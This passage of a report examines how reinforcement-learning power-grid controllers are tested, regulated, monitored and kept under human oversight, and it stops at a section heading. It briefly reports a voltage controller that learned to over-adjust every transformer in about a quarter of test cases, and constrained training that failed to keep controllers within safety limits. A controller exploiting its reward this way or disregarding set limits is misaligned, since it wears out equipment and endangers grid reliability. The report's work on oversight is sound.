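Market participants respond to the controller too. If it often cuts a wind farm's output at noon to relieve an overloaded line, the owner may install a battery or change the farm's bids, and after a few months the noon flows may no longer resemble the training data.

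Simulators also usually leave out the human operator. On a real grid, an operator may reconnect a line or call a power plant between two of the controller's steps. *RL2Grid* notes that real operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating, while Grid2Op lets overheated lines trip. A controller trained in Grid2Op has not practiced alongside a person dealing with the same overload.

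### RL2Grid: standard methods in a good simulator

*RL2Grid* shows how hard the problem is even without these complications. It has 39 tasks on grids with 14, 36 and 118 nodes. In 32, the controller switches lines and rearranges substations, and in the other seven it changes the output of power plants and any batteries. Each task lasts a simulated month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps, and ends early if the grid cannot meet demand or splits into islands. On some grids, maintenance takes lines out of service and a program disconnects others at random.

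The benchmark includes two rules based on operators' practice. Both bypass the learned policy while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. During that time, the first rule does nothing, and the second returns substations to their normal layout one at a time. The table shows the best average survival among the methods tested, as a share of the month. The switching results are for the easiest level, where the controller chooses among 50 actions that had kept the grid running longest in earlier simulations.

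| Grid | Switching, RL alone | Switching, RL with a rule | Changing plant output, RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 17% |
| 36 nodes, maintenance and random outages | 6% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 nodes, maintenance | 15% | 19% | 18% |
| 118 nodes, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 7% | 28% | 25% |

On the larger grids, even the best combination lasted only about eight days on average. The rules mattered more than the choice of learning method. On the 14-node grid, the rule of doing nothing in quiet periods raised the survival of DQN, the type of method Grid Mind used, from 7 to 86 per cent.

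Other controllers have achieved better results than these on such grids. Each training run here was limited to 48 hours, and the strongest competition entries also simulate possible actions before choosing one. These results still show that trial and error alone is not enough.

*RL2Grid* also tests whether a controller can learn to respect safety limits. One constraint forbids any loss of supply or splitting of the grid, and the other caps the total number of line overloads and forced disconnections over the month. The training method maximises

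reward − λ × (violations − permitted violations)

and raises the penalty λ for as long as there are too many violations. On the 14-node grid, controllers trained this way ran the grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than those trained without constraints. The likely reason, according to *RL2Grid*, is that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. Putting a limit into the training objective therefore does not ensure that the controller will respect it, which is one reason to add a separate safety filter.

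### Voltage control on the New England model

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* reports almost no failures when controllers were trained on inaccurate grid models and tested on the accurate one. The training models had errors in the lines' impedance, which determines how power flows and how voltage changes along a line. In one case a single line's impedance was wrong by 8 per cent, in another by 20 per cent, and in a third every line had a random error of up to 20 per cent either way.

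On a 200-node grid, controllers trained on inaccurate models corrected the voltage almost as well as one trained on the accurate model, usually in a single step. The model errors mainly affected a secondary aim, keeping transmission losses low.

The researchers then changed the grid's topology. They trained a controller on the New England model with 20 selected outages, each the loss of one or two components, and tested it on 10 new outages in 5,000 scenarios. The controller cleared every voltage violation in one step.

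These results come from narrow tests. The researchers introduced model errors only on the 14-node and 200-node grids, so they did not test the New England controller against a wrong model. In some of the New England training cases, the outage itself removed the voltage violation before the controller acted, which makes the task look easier than it is. Impedance errors are also mild, because the model's equations still fit the equipment and only the numbers are slightly off.

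A controller can learn to overuse equipment if its simulator doesn't account for wear. In one experiment, nothing initially discouraged the controller from adjusting transformers, and it adjusted all 17 of them in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. On a real grid, this would wear them out. The controller made fewer adjustments when the researchers rewarded it for leaving equipment alone.

### Brazil, 15 August 2023

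Brazil's blackout of August 2023 shows how a wrong model can mislead the experts who run a grid, although no learning controller was involved. At 08:30 a protection device wrongly opened a 500-kilovolt line between Quixadá and Fortaleza, in the north-east. According to *EMT Practices in ONS* (Rosa, 2024), the line was carrying about 2,000 megawatts and the region was exporting about 12,000. Wind and solar plants supplied almost 90 per cent of the region's generation.

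Under the N-1 rule, the grid should have withstood the loss. ONS's simulations of this outage showed a stable grid with every voltage in its normal range. On the real grid, voltage collapsed across most of the north-east, more lines tripped, and the national grid split into four islands, only one of which remained stable. TCU (2026), Brazil's federal audit court, puts the initial loss of load at 23,368 megawatts, about 35 per cent of the national total. Full restoration took more than six hours.

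When voltage drops, a plant should quickly supply reactive power to hold it up. According to ONS's official disturbance report, quoted by TCU, the cause was that wind and solar plants did this far less well than in the mathematical models their owners had sent to ONS. Michels (2023) uses ONS's preliminary report to compare the models, which predicted that the grid would recover by itself, with the measurements, which show a collapse.

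ONS could not reproduce the blackout with its official data. It succeeded only with information that the plants sent afterwards, according to an ONS statement quoted by Brasil de Fato. *Dynamic Analysis of the August 15th, 2023 Partial Blackout* (Pestana, Torres and colleagues, 2026) reports that ONS used recordings of the event to correct the models. This was necessary, but a model adjusted to match one blackout may still be wrong about the next.

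The weakness was known before the blackout. Many plants were operating under provisional approval, with models that nobody had checked against the finished plant. In a 2020 inspection, the regulator, Aneel, found 433 plants with overdue requirements of various kinds. Responding to a 2022 consultation, ONS warned that outdated models could lead to wrong transmission limits. It later argued that the rules did not allow it to keep a plant off the grid for lack of a validated model. Aneel objected that ONS had not properly reported the risk, but TCU concludes that Aneel knew of it too. Around March 2025, about 78 per cent of the wind and solar plants that ONS dispatches still did not meet the requirements for commissioning reports and real models.

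After the blackout, once ONS had put the plants' observed performance into its models, it lowered the north-east's export limit from 13,000 megawatts to 8,000. On the morning of the blackout the region was exporting 12,000 megawatts, which was within the old limit but far above the new one. A controller trained on the old models would have learned to treat that level as safe, and a safety filter that used the same models would have allowed it.

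### A test sequence

No agreed test procedure exists for such software yet. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) describes GridData, a European project that began designing a uniform framework in June 2025, but its five subjects are forecasting and detection tasks, such as predicting congestion. The sequence below is one workable way to test a controller. The criteria are examples. Each company would have to set its own and agree on them with whoever accepts the evidence.

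| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Example of a criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded days | Whether the controller copes with real data and gives valid commands in time | How the real grid would have responded | A year of days from after the training period, with no invalid commands and an explanation for every simulated violation |
| Stress tests with chosen failures | Which failures the controller can handle, and whether the fallback takes over in the others | Failures that nobody thought of; how often failures occur | The grid stays secure after every credible single outage and every data fault on the list |
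| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Whether real devices and communication links work with the controller at full speed | How the rest of the grid behaves | 300 successful handoffs to the fallback in a row, each within the time limit |
| Shadow mode | How live data errors, maintenance and unusual days affect the proposals | How the grid would have responded to them | A year of operation, with accurate predictions of the effects of the operators' own actions |
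| Advice | How operators use the proposals, and how the grid responds to those they accept | What the rejected proposals would have done | Operators catch bad plans in simulator drills, and the measured effects of accepted plans match the predictions |
| Limited live authority | How the controller performs on real equipment in a small operating envelope | Rare failures; performance outside the envelope | Enough failure-free time, given the harm that a failure could do |

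For the replay, engineers should choose test days that come after the training period. The Jiangsu team instead shuffled all its data together before choosing test days.

Stress tests should include errors in the model. Engineers could repeat each outage with wind and solar plants providing only half of their modelled voltage support, and then none. In Brazil, such a test would probably have exposed the danger even though nobody knew how much support the plants would actually provide.

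The most developed protocol for this kind of testing is AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, which sets out two validation campaigns in digital environments. According to CORDIS, the protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across electricity, railways and air traffic. It covers technical performance, robustness and safety, and the balance between human and AI. Programs called perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the protocol measures how well the AI recovers. For example, if a false reading leads two controllers to overload a line, the one that corrects it in two steps is more resilient than the one that takes twelve. The protocol also measures users' trust, workload and experience, which most reinforcement learning benchmarks do not. Because the campaigns take place in digital environments, a grid operator would still need to test the controller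 with real hardware and live data.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real devices, such as a relay and the controller's own computer, to a simulator that calculates the grid in real time. The devices receive signals as if they were on the grid, so the test can reveal a delayed message or a command in the wrong format. Enlit's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition* describes a planned facility that will work with TenneT and use such simulators to stress-test grid AI.

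ONS now relies on similar tests for power plants. Rosa explains that ONS used to check a plant's model only during commissioning, when some functions, such as the response to a fault, are hard to test. Owners must now provide a detailed model earlier, with evidence from laboratory or hardware-in-the-loop tests that it matches the real equipment. The detailed model is then used to check the simpler one in ONS's studies of the whole grid. A company could use the same method to check the simulator that trains its controller.

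### Why replay and shadow mode cannot show the grid's response

Suppose a recorded day has a line at 98 per cent of its limit at 14:00. The operator redispatched, and by 14:05 the line was at 90 per cent. In a replay, the controller instead proposes splitting a substation and predicts 85 per cent. Engineers cannot check this prediction against the record, because nobody split the substation. They can simulate the split, but the result then depends on the simulator's errors. They also cannot continue the replay with the recorded data from 14:05, because those data describe the grid after the operator's redispatch.

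Shadow mode uses live data but has the same problem, because each proposal starts from a grid that the operators have shaped. A controller in charge since morning might have split three substations by the afternoon, and a shadow test never reaches that layout. A year of sensible proposals therefore does not show what happens when the controller's own actions accumulate.

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. They give each recorded action the weight

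probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy took it

If operators split a substation in 10 per cent of similar situations and the controller would do so in 50 per cent, each recorded split counts five times. If operators never split it, the records contain no splits to weight. The method therefore cannot evaluate the controller's most original actions, which may be its most useful and its most dangerous.

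Shadow mode can, however, test the simulator. Whenever an operator acts, engineers can compare the simulator's prediction with what happened. If the simulator predicts 430 megawatts on a line and the meter shows 455, they have found an error to investigate. But these comparisons cover only the actions operators choose, mostly on ordinary days, and the error in Brazil's models did not show up on such days.

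The advice stage is the first in which engineers can measure how the grid responds to the controller's proposals. The results may look too good, because operators accept only the proposals they consider safe. Giving the controller limited live authority removes this bias. Engineers can also compare the controller fairly with the existing method by randomly choosing which days each one runs. This is a stricter version of the daily alternation in the cooling trials with Trane.

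### The arithmetic of rare failures

A controller can pass every stage and still have a fault that causes a blackout once every few years. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5 per cent likely. The same formula works for time, with years in place of trials:

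| Years without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year |
| 30 | 1 in 10 years |
| 300 | 1 in 100 years |

To show that a controller fails less than once in ten years, a company would need about 30 years without a failure, or about 47 years in total if one failure occurred in that time.

Counting shorter periods does not help. A year has about 105,000 five-minute steps, and a year without a failure gives an upper bound of 3/105,000 per step, which is still three failures a year. The trials also have to be different in the way that matters. The New England controller passed 5,000 scenarios, but they contained only ten new outages. As evidence about unfamiliar outages, that is closer to ten trials, and it is compatible with failure in up to 26 per cent of them. (For so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

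Thirty similar grids running the same controller could provide 30 years of experience in one year, whereas on a single grid the equipment and the controller would change long before 30 years had passed. But a storm or a faulty update that hit all thirty grids at once would count as only one trial.

A company can shorten the wait by testing parts of the system separately. Suppose the controller makes at most ten dangerous proposals a year, and the safety filter catches all of 300 dangerous proposals in a test. The filter misses at most about 1 per cent, so at most about one dangerous action would reach the grid every ten years. This calculation fails if the controller and the filter rely on the same wrong model.

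### What simulated years may count for

A computer can simulate thousands of years of operation, but these cannot simply replace real ones. A real failure occurs either in a situation where the simulator would also have shown a failure, or in one that the simulator gets wrong:

real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the simulator + rate of situations the simulator gets wrong

If the controller runs for 3,000 simulated years without a failure, the first term is at most about one in 1,000 years, but the second term does not change. With ONS's old data, simulations of the Quixadá–Fortaleza outage would have shown a stable grid however many times they were run.

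Recordings of real events can limit the second term. Suppose a grid has 12 sudden line losses a year and the company has good recordings from ten years, or 120 events. If the simulator reproduces all of them, it gets at most 3/120 = 2.5 per cent of such events wrong, or 0.3 a year. The result of the 3,000 simulated years adds little to this, so the bound on failures after line losses is about 0.3 a year, or one in just over three years. Ten failure-free years of real operation would give the same bound.

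In this example, the company checks the simulator against recordings of the real grid, and the simulated years count for as many real years as those recordings cover. The recordings already exist, so the company does not have to wait ten years. But engineers must finalize the model before comparing it with the recordings, since a model adjusted to fit them would pass automatically. Old recordings may also come from a grid with far fewer wind and solar plants, and none of them show how the grid responds to actions that only the controller would take.

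Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none. A single simulated blackout can reveal a real weakness, if engineers confirm that the real grid would fail the same way. Engineers can also test rare events many times, for example by simulating a once-in-20-years outage 10,000 times with different loads and weather.

No feasible test can show in advance that a controller able to black out a region will fail rarely enough. The company can instead limit the harm a failure could cause. If a failure would only shift the voltage in one district until local voltage regulators corrected it, one failure a year might be acceptable, and three years without a failure would be enough evidence that the controller meets that standard. Even after those three years, the controller should still need an operator's approval to split a major substation.

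## Getting approval, going live and managing changes

In late 2026, the grid operator that wants to use a learning controller usually decides whether its test results are good enough for it to go live. NERC appears to have no standard that certifies learning controllers, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI do not begin until December 2027.

### What North American regulators have done

NERC writes reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those that apply in the United States. In 2026 both have mainly dealt with AI as a consumer of electricity. NERC committed in March to file its first new or revised standards for large computing loads by 31 December, and FERC directed it to submit such rules, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). NERC (2026) also scheduled a May alert on large loads, with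 30 questions for grid operators and planners to answer by August.

FERC (2026) came closer to the subject in its agenda for a conference on grid software. It planned a panel on whether software can find opportunities for technologies such as transmission switching and manage their use. That would include topology actions, but a panel discussion sets no binding rules. In a March talk, Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, still described AI as applied statistics that supports human decisions.

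Utility Dive reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI and cited risk. It lists load forecasting and vegetation management among the industry's uses of AI, which raise different problems from a controller that operates switches.

### PRC-012: how a remedial action scheme gets approval

The closest existing model is NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). NERC's board adopted the original version in 2005. According to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC called that version a "fill in the blank" standard and objected that it assigned responsibilities to the wrong regional bodies. FERC approved the current version in 2017.

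| When | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a scheme enters service, changes its function or retires | Owner | Describe its purpose, actions, logic and possible malfunctions to the reliability coordinator |
| Within four months | Reliability coordinator | Review the scheme; the owner must resolve every reliability issue to get approval |
| Within 120 days of an operation, or a failure to operate | Owner | Analyse whether the scheme responded correctly and had unintended effects |
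| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | Owner | Write a plan to correct it, then carry the plan out |
| At least every five years | Planning coordinator | Check that the scheme still works and does not interfere with others |
| At least every six years | Owner | Test how the scheme functions |
| At least every year | Reliability coordinator | Update a database of all schemes |

NERC chose the reliability coordinator as reviewer because it sees the widest area and has few business ties to the owner. The database also addresses a problem from 2011, when San Diego's coordinator did not know a separation scheme existed.

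Reviewers consider whether a scheme could act when it should not, or fail to act when it should. In general, the grid must stay within its limits if a single faulty component causes either failure. NERC exempts "limited impact" schemes from this requirement because neither failure can cause cascading or instability. Their functional tests can be 12 years apart.

### Where the model breaks for a learned policy

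A learning controller may not count as a remedial action scheme, because such schemes respond to defined events, while a learned policy responds to whatever it observes. A company could still follow PRC-012 voluntarily, but several steps would not work as written.

The reviewer has to check that the scheme's logic links the right actions to the right conditions. If a scheme trips a generator when either of two lines fails, its logic can be written out in a few sentences. A policy that observes 20 lines, each in or out of service, faces about a million combinations, not counting differences in load or voltage. Its neural network determines an action for each combination, but nobody can tell what those actions are by inspecting the network.

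Functional tests have a similar problem. Engineers feed known grid states to a scheme and compare its response with the expected one. But nobody has written down the right response for most of the states a learning controller will meet, so engineers can test only whether its actions stay within the limits and whether those actions help.

Analysing every operation is practical only when operations are rare. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and no team can investigate them all. The company needs a rule for choosing which decisions to investigate, for example every override, every switch to fallback and a random sample of the rest.

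Changes cause the most trouble. PRC-012 counts new logic as a functional modification unless it only corrects an existing error, but it does not count a new arming threshold if nothing else changes. Engineers who retrain a neural network to fix one bad decision might call that an error correction, yet retraining can alter every number in the network and could change thousands of other decisions. If they retrained every three months and each review took four months, a version would be out of date before it was approved.

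A better approach is for reviewers to approve the safeguards around the policy (the operating envelope, the safety filter and the fallback) and assume that the policy may choose the worst permitted action. Suppose the envelope allows the controller to switch only 12 capacitors and reactors, which have 2¹² = 4,096 on-off combinations. Engineers can simulate each combination with each of 100 credible outages, or about 410,000 cases. At a tenth of a second per case, this takes one computer about 11 hours. They would repeat the simulations for several levels of load and generation. They would also limit how often the controller may switch, because steady-state calculations ignore the effects of rapid switching. If the grid stays secure in every case, reviewers have good reason to consider the controller's impact limited, however it chooses its actions.

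Checking layouts one by one works only for small envelopes. Ten substations with 10¹⁵ layouts have too many to check this way, so approval has to depend on the safety filter or on an operator's consent.

### When the EU treats a controller as high-risk

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against events that would injure people or damage property. Systems that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify. The user must also be a "critical entity", a company that its national government has identified as essential under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk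 at a national transmission operator but not at a small distribution company.

The draft came out in May 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. Applied to grid controllers at a critical entity, the draft suggests the following:

| System | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns operators of a coming overload | Not high-risk | The draft excludes a very similar outage warning tool |
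| Recommends topology actions | Probably not high-risk | The operator decides, and other safeguards remain |
| Adjusts set points by itself to cut losses | Unclear | Its purpose is optimisation, but it acts directly on the grid |
| Switches lines by itself to prevent damage from overloads | Probably high-risk | It performs a protective function |
| Learned check that supervises an automatic protection scheme | Probably high-risk | The draft includes systems that supervise a safety function |

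The set-point controller is hard to classify because the draft's examples support both answers. The Commission excludes forecasts of grid imbalance because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that forecast errors can affect grid stability. But it includes AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights. A controller that changes the output of 12 power plants is more like the traffic-light system than the forecasts.

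Two of the electricity examples are hard to reconcile because many control room tools fit both. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it does so to support decisions about load distribution or stability, but not when it does so for a human operator to check.

Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. On a grid, relays nearly always protect the equipment, so few controllers would count as high-risk if this test were read generously. But relays protect a line by disconnecting it, and in 2003 these disconnections spread the blackout. A controller could cut off power to a whole region without damaging a single transformer. The draft's focus on physical damage fits poorly with the AI Act's explanation of the high-risk category, which mentions large-scale danger to life and health and disruption of social and economic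 activity.

Companies cannot avoid the classification by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the guidelines require assessing the system as a whole, except for separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work. A grid operator should therefore classify the policy, its safety filter and the rule that switches to fallback as one system.

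### Duties from December 2027

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. It postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties are largely unchanged.

The provider, which develops the controller, has to manage the controller's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data and keep technical documentation. It must also build in automatic logging and human oversight, write instructions for use, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure, the provider then assesses the controller's compliance itself, without an outside certification body, so even a fully compliant controller may reach the grid without an independent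 technical review.

The grid operator, as deployer, has to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system, make sure the input data it controls are suitable, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A company that trains its own controller has the duties of both provider and deployer.

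Incident reporting mostly falls under rules other than the AI Act. The directive that defines critical entities requires them to report disruptions of essential services within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft would have them report separately under the AI Act only if fundamental rights were at stake, for example if an AI system managing power supply discriminated against low-income areas.

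Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to install a controller early and then leave its design unchanged, which would be bad on a grid that changes every year.

### What security agencies recommend

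In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2025) is voluntary and is the most specific official advice on live control.

The agencies do not rule out active control by AI without a person in the loop, but they advise companies to limit it because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state should trigger human intervention. They are stricter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

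On failsafes, they recommend that companies:

- set thresholds of performance and safety below which control returns to a non-AI system
- keep conventional automation or manual control available for every process that uses AI
- add the AI's new ways of failing, and the steps for bypassing it, to existing safety and incident procedures
- negotiate with suppliers over when AI features can be switched off, with the operator in control of the switch

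The guidance leaves the numbers to each company. For example, it recommends performance indicators but does not suggest a way to measure overrides. CISA and its partners also acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly for office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial plants, so a grid operator cannot simply buy a certified product.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back in. That works for a tool that displays advice on a separate screen, but a live controller also needs a way to send commands. The company can run the controller inside the control network, or let commands enter only through the safety filter, which would reject any command that isn't one of a few permitted types.

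### Widening authority in stages

Since no regulator sets the pace, the company has to decide how quickly a controller gains authority. A voltage controller might progress like this:

| Stage | What it may operate | When | Earliest next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two capacitors | Day shift, ordinary load | After three months |
| 2 | The same two capacitors | All hours | After a full year of seasons |
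| 3 | All 12 capacitors and reactors | All hours, except during storm warnings | After two more years |
| 4 | Also the voltage set points of generators, with an operator's approval | All hours, except during storm warnings | No fixed date |

Each step adds either equipment or conditions, with few changes at once, so that engineers can trace a new problem to its cause. To move to the next step, the company needs accurate predictions of the controller's effects, an explanation for every switch to fallback, and successful takeover drills, as well as enough time at the current step. People outside the project team should decide whether to move up, since the team has an interest in showing progress.

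Permissions should expire. If stage 2 lapses after 18 months unless someone renews it, the controller returns to stage 1 when a review is forgotten. Without an expiry date, the controller would keep its authority while the evidence for it went out of date. Operators should be warned several weeks before a permission expires, so that they don't discover in the middle of a shift that the controller is no longer allowed to run half its equipment.

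### Logs that can reproduce a decision

A useful log lets an engineer run a past decision again and get the same action. It has to contain:

- every reading as the controller received it, with its time and any quality warning
- the exact versions of the policy, safety filter, grid model and limits
- the proposed action, the predicted result and the filter's verdict, including for rejected proposals
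- the commands, the equipment's confirmations and the measured result
- what the operator saw and did, with a reason for any override

If the policy makes random choices, the log also needs the random seed, the number the computer used to generate those choices. CISA and its partners add that the AI should have its own identity in the records, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of people and other machines.

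The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a grid, because engineers could not compare this winter with the last one. Keeping several years of logs would cost little more. A controller that takes in 10,000 readings of eight bytes each every five minutes needs 80 kilobytes of storage per step, or about 8.4 gigabytes a year.

Engineers can test the log by replaying one randomly chosen decision each week. If the replay gives a different result, something is missing from the record. A matching result doesn't explain why the controller made the decision, so engineers can then change one input at a time and replay it again. If the controller acted when a line's reading was 480 megawatts but would have waited at 495, that reading mattered to the decision.

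### Signs of drift

Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as the grid changes from the conditions in which the controller learned. New solar panels, a retired power plant or a change in market rules can cause it. The earliest sign is often a growing gap between predicted and measured results. If the flow on a line is usually within 5 megawatts of the prediction and the typical error grows to 8 megawatts over a month, engineers should look for the cause while the errors are still harmless.

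Rejections by the safety filter are another sign. Suppose the filter normally rejects 2 per cent of 288 proposals a day, or about six. If rejections were independent, a day with 13 or more would occur by chance only about twice a year. In practice they cluster on difficult days, so the company should set its alarm level from the controller's own history. It should also investigate an unusually long run without rejections, because the filter may have stopped working.

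Some changes are known in advance, so nobody should wait for the statistics to detect them. In an example from PRC-012, a scheme watches two lines between a power plant and a city. The company later connects new customers partway along one line, splitting it into two sections. The scheme now has to watch three sections, so it needs a new review. A learning controller also needs a new review before such a connection goes live.

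### The rate of overrides and the reasons for them

An override rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for the overrides. If operators reject 40 of 800 proposals in April and 16 of 800 in June, the controller may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. Review times and drill results help to show which happened. So do the recorded reasons, if operators can choose from a short list such as bad data, a conflict with maintenance, an unsafe plan, or a better plan of their own.

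Each reason for overriding the controller calls for a different response. If the controller's plans repeatedly conflict with maintenance, it lacks the work schedule, and better training will not fix that. Several unsafe plans in a month justify immediately narrowing its operating envelope. If operators keep preferring their own plans, engineers can simulate both sets of plans to see which worked better, though the simulator may share the controller's errors.

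Managers should not set a target for the override rate. Operators who know the company wants fewer than 2 per cent of actions overridden will hesitate over an override they ought to make. The count of actions should also leave out those that were over before anyone could examine them, since they lower the rate without showing that operators agreed.

### Retraining makes a new controller

A controller should not keep learning while in service, because its test results no longer apply once its policy changes. Engineers should train a copy, give it a new version number and put it through the full test sequence while the approved version stays in service.

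| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| An operator narrows the limits | Nothing beforehand, but check that the remaining actions are sufficient |
| Engineers correct one line's limit in the safety filter | Filter tests for that line and its neighbours |
| A new line or large power plant connects | Grid model checks, stress tests and alarm thresholds |
| Engineers retrain the policy, or change its reward or inputs | The full test sequence, followed by a period of advice only |

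Reviewing a retrained controller is more manageable if engineers compare it with the old version. They can run both on a year of recorded states, about 105,000 in total. If the new version chooses a different action in 3 per cent of them, that leaves about 3,150 cases, which engineers can sort by type and by how much the predicted flows differ. They should look most closely at differences unrelated to the reason for retraining. They also have to recalibrate the rules for calling an operator and switching to fallback.

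CISA and its partners recommend updating models continuously with new data and validating them in simulation before deployment. Continuous updating is hard to combine with an approval that takes months. The AI Act partly solves this for systems that continue to learn, because changes the provider described in its original assessment and documentation do not require a new assessment. A company could specify in advance that it will retrain once a year with the same inputs, envelope and tests.

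Strict rules for retraining may lead engineers to leave a known fault in place to avoid months of work. The company can reduce that temptation by narrowing the envelope immediately, which needs no approval, and correcting the policy in the next planned version. It can also return to the previous version, but only if that version has passed tests on the current grid.

### Returning to service after an override

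Most overrides need no special procedure. If an operator rejects one proposal because a crew is working nearby, the controller can continue. A return procedure is necessary when someone has paused or disconnected the controller because its behaviour or its data looked wrong. Before it acts again:

- Engineers should have found the cause, or excluded the equipment and conditions in which the fault appeared.
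- Operators should have completed or cancelled every unfinished command.
- Someone should have compared the controller's inputs with independent measurements.
- A test command should have travelled all the way to the equipment and produced the expected change.
- A person who did not make the repair should have approved it.
- The control room operator on shift should agree to the time of the return.

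The test command guards against a repeat of 2003, when MISO's state estimator worked by hand but its automatic trigger was still off.

If engineers cannot find the cause, the controller can go back to giving advice, and its proposals may provide more evidence. Pressure to restore full control will grow as the company loses savings, so the company has to write down the conditions for restoring it before the first incident.

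### A worked example

In the following illustrative timeline, a controller may move up to 60 megawatts of generation from plant B to the cheaper plant A. Each megawatt it moves adds 0.3 megawatts to a line with a 500-megawatt limit, and the plants change output by 5 megawatts a minute. The line's meter froze at 470 megawatts at 13:50, and by 14:00 the real flow is 478 megawatts. For simplicity, demand stays constant after 14:00.

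| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | The controller moves 20 megawatts to plant A and predicts that the line will go from 470 to 476 |
| 14:05 | The real flow is 484, but the meter still reads 470. The mismatch triggers a warning. The controller orders another 20 megawatts, and the filter approves because it uses the same meter |
| 14:06 | The operator checks the meter at the other end of the line, which reads about 486 |
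| 14:08 | The operator pauses the controller, cancels the last 5 megawatts of the order and starts the fallback. The line carries 488.5 |
| 14:15 | The fallback, using the working meter, has moved 35 megawatts back to plant B. The line carries 478 |
| 14:38 | The controller has been out of service for 30 minutes, so the operator informs the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours |
| 15:30 | Engineers replay the 14:05 decision. With 470 as input they get the same order. With 486, the controller waits |
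| 16:40 | A technician restarts a frozen communication unit, and the two meters agree again |
| Wednesday | Engineers change the filter to use the higher of the two readings and test it on recorded meter failures |
| Thursday | An independent reviewer approves the change. The controller returns in advice mode |
| Friday | A test command moves 20 megawatts, and both meters show the expected change of 6. The controller resumes control with a limit of 20 megawatts |
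| Two weeks later | The company restores the 60-megawatt limit |

The operator acted within three minutes because the written procedure required only comparing the two meters and pausing the controller if they differed by more than 10 megawatts. If nobody had responded, the controller could have moved only 60 megawatts in total. The line would have reached 478 + 18 = 496 megawatts, still under its limit. A larger envelope or rising demand that afternoon would have overloaded the line while the screen showed 470 megawatts.

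The replay also showed that the policy did not need retraining. Its action was reasonable for a line at 470 megawatts, but the meter was faulty and the filter accepted its reading. Without the log, engineers might have spent months retraining the policy and left the filter unchanged.

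## What carries over to other autonomous AI

In the worked example, when the line's meter froze, the operator compared two meters and paused the controller within three minutes, without knowing how its neural network had chosen the action. People increasingly supervise AI systems that they can stop but whose decisions they can't follow. Whether this counts as control depends on how control is defined.

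### Two conditions for meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate on autonomous weapons. It meant that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The demand came without a detailed theory, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply for civilian systems as well. In their view, a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions:

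- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

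The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

A civilian system can fail both conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system. The system did not track the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when it denied someone rations.

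### A controller that operators can stop but not follow

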